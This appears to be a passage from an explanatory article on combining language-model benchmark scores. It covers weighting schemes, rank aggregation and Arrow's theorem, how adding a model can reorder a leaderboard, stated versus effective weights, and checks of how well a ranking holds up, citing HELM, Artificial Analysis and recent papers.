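Averaging the scores from the two formats gives each format half the weight, but each material proposal then counts as much as about 19 biology questions. Such unequal weighting can make a ranking less stable. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, sorted its 40 datasets into 16 groups and gave each group equal weight. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, redrew the datasets at random many times to see how often the top two models would swap places. The models swapped 22% of the time when the datasets were grouped and 14% of the time when they were not.

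In all three averages, a weighted gain on one task offsets an equal weighted loss on another. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that this favours developers who work on whichever task is easiest to improve.

The geometric mean treats equal percentage gains as equal. For model A, going from 0.40 to 0.44 on open tasks is worth as much as going from 0.80 to 0.88 on multiple choice, so the weaker score has more influence on the total. Multiplying all the ratings by a constant doesn't change the order of the models, but subtracting a floor can. A model that scores zero on either part scores zero overall.

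Average rank and win rate always agree if every model takes every task and there are no ties, because

win rate = (number of models − average rank) / (number of models − 1).

Both avoid the problem of finding a common scale. They also ignore the size of every lead.

A minimum standard stops a good score on one part from making up for a bad score on another. It suits work where one failure is unacceptable, but noise can change the result for scores near the minimum. B's score of 0.45 is exactly at the minimum, so B would fail about half the time on new sets of equally hard tasks.

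Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of language models, applies minimum standards inside individual tasks. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model gets zero on an office-automation task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, however many objectives it completed. This is the same idea as failing any cloning plan with a wrong DNA end.

### How a third model can change the order

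Now add a model C, which comes last on the three multiple-choice tasks and second on the two open ones, where A drops to third:

| | A, without C | B, without C | A, with C | B, with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on each multiple-choice task | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank on each open task | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average rank | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Without C, A leads B with an average rank of 1.4 to 1.6. With C in the table, B leads A by 1.6 to 1.8, though A's and B's answers are the same. C is worse than B on every task but better than A on the two open tasks, so A now ranks two places below B on those tasks instead of one. An average of ranks therefore measures the distance between two models by counting how many other models rank between them.

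B's developer could therefore put B in first place by releasing a smaller version of it. Perlitz and colleagues found a real case in HELM, which ranked models by win rate. Its top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the table included the weaker Cohere Medium. They regard this as the expected case, because companies usually release a model in several sizes with similar strengths. (HELM's own ranking matters less now, since Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* has been in maintenance mode since June 2026.)

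The added model doesn't have to be a close relative. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on a set of history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Rankings built from pairwise comparisons have the same weakness, which matters for benchmarks that grade open tasks by comparing answers. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), 42% of models gained at least one place because of a single unrelated model. Some of this movement is noise, since removing comparisons at random also changes the rankings. But for 38% of models, adding or removing one other model gave a bigger boost than random removal could. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and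 Manipulation* (2026) reports that removing one influential model moved up to 28 others, by up to 13 places.

### Tasks as voters

This is an old problem in the theory of voting. If each task is a voter and each model a candidate, a ranked benchmark is an election, and Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, applies to it. With three or more models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

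- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the individual tasks.
- If every task puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each task ranks A against B.

Average rank violates the last condition, as adding model C showed, but majority voting between pairs of models satisfies it. In the example, A beats B on three of the five tasks, and adding other models doesn't change that. A also beats C on three tasks of five, so A ranks first with or without C.

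But majority voting can break the first condition by producing a cycle, where no ranking agrees with every pairwise result. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MLLU's formal logic questions, with one vote each for accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

How often majority voting produces a circle depends on how much the voters disagree. When Gordienko and colleagues used three measures of accuracy, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so 81% of the time. If a benchmark produces a circle, they suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the team can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

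Another option is the Kemeny rule, which picks the overall ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. For the three models above, it gives the ranking A, B, C. *Metritocracy* notes that researchers have proposed approximating the Kemeny rule with the Borda count, which orders models the same way average ranks do.

The Kemeny rule can also combine rankings from several graders. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), several models ranked the same answers, and the Kemeny rule's combined ranking matched human rankings better than those from single graders or the other voting rules.

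Many of the proposals that *Metritocracy* (2025) lists aim to make rankings more robust, but no voting rule can settle how much each format should count. If each format gets one vote, the result is a tie whenever the two disagree. Suppose instead that each task gets one vote, and that model A wins the three multiple-choice tasks while model B wins the two open ones. A then wins three to two only because the team wrote more multiple-choice tasks.

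Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that average scores. Adding C can't change A's 0.600 or B's 0.605, provided the scale doesn't depend on which models are in the table. Averaging scores therefore swaps a dependence on the other models for a dependence on the scale. Artificial Analysis handles this with a fixed formula. One part of its index uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a number. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index and converts it to

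(Elo − 500) / 2000,

with limits at 0 and 1. Later arrivals can't change that contribution, though the range from 500 to 2500 is still a choice.

### Variety makes rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt also tested benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task but should leave their order the same. This effectively lowers the task's weight in the average. They then searched for the combination of changes that would alter the overall ranking most.

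The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more the ranking could move. The correlation between the two was 0.96 across the benchmarks, though the data seem to include two artificial extremes, which would strengthen it. On OpenLLM, a varied set of six tasks, some model could in the worst case move about 45 places in a table of 100, even when every task kept at least half of its original answers. Keeping at least half changes the tasks' relative weights by a factor of two at most, and sensible people could easily disagree by that much.

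If a benchmark adds open tasks because they test something different, its ranking will probably depend more on the weights. If the open tasks ranked the models exactly as multiple choice does, the weights would hardly matter, but the open tasks would also add little to the ranking. A team can measure how differently the tasks rank the models, and how much the combined ranking depends on the weights, with *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

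### Stated and effective weights

Even a simple average may not weight the parts as it seems to. A part's stated weight is the number the team multiplies it by. Its effective weight is the share of the composite's variation that it supplies, which also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If the stated weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the standard deviations across models are *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the correlation is *r*, the effective weight of the second part is

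(*w*₂²*s*₂² + *w*₁*w*₂*s*₁*s*₂*r*) / (*w*₁²*s*₁² + *w*₂²*s*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*s*₁*s*₂*r*).

Suppose the stated weights are equal, multiple-choice scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, graded scores have one of 0.10, and the correlation is 0.7. The equal weights cancel, which leaves

(0.0100 + 0.0028) / (0.0016 + 0.0100 + 0.0056) = 0.0128 / 0.0172 = 74%.

The team has announced a 50:50 split, but the graded part accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the combined score. For the two parts to contribute equally to that variation, the team would have to give multiple choice a stated weight of 71%.

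Whether the graded scores should have more influence on the ranking depends on why they are more spread out. If the models really do differ more at writing procedures, the extra influence is fine. If the grader is erratic, its errors carry over into the composite. For example, if 40% of the variance in the graded scores were error, that error alone would make up 0.0040 / 0.0172 = 23% of the variance in the composite.

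Effective weights also change as models improve. Once the leading models all score near the maximum on multiple choice, the spread of those scores might fall to 0.01. The graded part would then account for 93% of the variation, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on the grader, even if the stated weights stayed the same. A team that publishes a composite should recalculate the effective weights for the models it is comparing and print them beside the stated ones.

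### Grounds for choosing weights

The best basis for weighting the formats is the importance of the work each one represents. Equal weights favor B over A because B scores 5 points higher on open tasks and only 4 points lower on multiple choice. A laboratory that wants help drafting procedures would probably accept that trade, while a publisher that wants to check textbook answers probably wouldn't. A chemist can judge a trade like this more easily than choose a percentage. Weights are harder to set this way for a public benchmark, because its many users want different things.

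Weighting by reliability gives the noisier part less influence. This suits exams better than benchmarks, since a benchmark team can often add tasks instead.

Statistical methods set weights that best summarise the pattern in the scores. They are useful for describing a set of results, but they favour whatever most of the tasks measure. The pattern can also change with the models, so weights that fit the models of 2024 might not fit those of 2026. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that variously found one, two and three underlying abilities in language models, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models the researchers tested.

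Equal weights are easy to explain, and nobody can accuse the team of tuning them to favour a model. But the team still has to decide what to treat equally. In the opening example, multiple choice got 90% of the weight when items counted equally, 60% when tasks did and 50% when formats did. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of its index to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Within those categories, single evaluations count for anything from 5% to 15%. Equal weights are a reasonable fallback when a benchmark isn't meant for a particular user, as long as everyone recognises that they are still a choice.

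### The case for one number

If the benchmark doesn't combine the scores, readers who have to pick one model will combine them in their heads, with weights they never state and may not apply consistently. Artificial Analysis accepts that its index won't suit every use but considers it the most useful single comparison of language models available.

The best argument against relying on a combined score is that the publisher's weights may be wrong for the reader. Raschka, who compares language models on a public website, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall on the index. It scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A chemist who saw only the overall score would expect the model to be twice as good at science as its science score shows.

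A single number is also convenient for tracking progress. Epoch AI used its capabilities index to find that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These findings would be hard to extract from a table of dozens of benchmarks. But an index doesn't show what a new leader does better, so it is a poor guide to progress in a particular kind of work.

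### The case for separate scores

If the two formats test different abilities, a combined score hides how well a model did on each. A model with a combined score of 0.60 could have scored 0.60 on both parts, or 0.80 on multiple choice and 0.40 on the graded answers. The second model might be useless for writing procedures. Perlitz and colleagues advise benchmark designers not to combine scores for distinct abilities when they can avoid it.

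Defenders of composites can answer that separate scores are easy to exploit, because each developer can advertise the score on which its model leads. SciKnowEval has 78 tasks, so reporting a separate score for each would give almost every developer something to advertise.

Multiple-choice accuracy and model-graded scores also have different errors, and reporting them separately lets readers see which results depend on the grader. Even a proper confidence interval on a composite score usually covers random error but not a grader's biases, such as a preference for bullet points.

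The case for separate scores seems stronger when there are only two formats. A single number is useful mostly because it replaces a table too large to read, and a table with two columns is easy to read. A composite is worth adding when someone has a decision to make and can say what the weights are for. Even then, it is unnecessary if one model leads on both parts, because that model will have the higher average whatever the weights.

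### Checking whether a ranking holds up

A team that wants a composite score should decide what it is for, and fix the weights, rescaling, grader and treatment of refusals, before testing any models. In the opening example, anyone who saw the scores first could have made either model win by choosing a defensible rule.

The results should then include both parts with their intervals. If open scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across items, the example looks like this:

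| | Multiple choice | Open tasks | Average of the formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.600 ± 0.03 |
| Model B | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.605 ± 0.03 |

B's lead of 0.005 is much smaller than the uncertainty, so the result is effectively a tie, although a paired comparison on the same items would be more precise.

Reporting the weight at which the order changes also helps. A leads by 0.04 on multiple choice and B by 0.05 on open tasks, so A comes first if multiple choice has more than 0.05 / (0.04 + 0.05) = 56% of the weight. Readers can compare that figure with their own priorities. If the experts a team consults suggest weights for multiple choice ranging from 40% to 70%, the team shouldn't name a winner.

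Some rankings pass this check easily. In Feng and colleagues' SciKnowEval results, GPT-4o ranked better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet only at the memory and comprehension levels, and only slightly. Even if those two levels each counted for 40% of the total and the other three split the rest equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still come first. Fifth and sixth place are much less secure, since removing three typical reasoning tasks would put Llama 3 70B ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

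Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three simple checks on a claim that one model is better than another. Here they are for A's lead over B when the team averages the tasks:

| Check | Oh's threshold | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across tasks | Above 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Share of tasks won | Above 60% | 60% |
| Share of tasks whose removal would reverse the order | Above 20% | 20% |

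A fails all three checks. Dropping the materials questions alone would put B ahead. Oh applied the checks to the top models on ten public leaderboards and found that between 39% and 75% of the pairs of models failed at least one. On MMLU, the failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57, so adding similar tasks doesn't solve the problem.

These thresholds are conventions, and a benchmark that mixes formats will often fail the second check because its tasks are supposed to favour different models. Oh leaves open whether a failure reflects varied tasks or weak evidence. Either way, "has the highest average on this benchmark" is a safer claim than "is the best model for science".

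The last check is to regrade the open answers with a grader from another developer. If B's lead on open tasks fell from 0.05 to 0.03 under the new grader, A would rank first at any multiple-choice weight above 43%, including equal weights.

Artificial Analysis did something like this in August 2026, when it replaced the graders for three of its evaluations with GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported that most models moved by less than a point on the index, the largest change was a gain of 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is encouraging, but at least two of the three evaluations ask for short answers that a grader can check against a reference, which is the easiest kind of grading. The update also changed the version of another evaluation, so the new grader may not account for all of the movement. Swapping graders would be a harder test for a ranking based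 on rated procedures, and whoever publishes the ranking would need to run that test.
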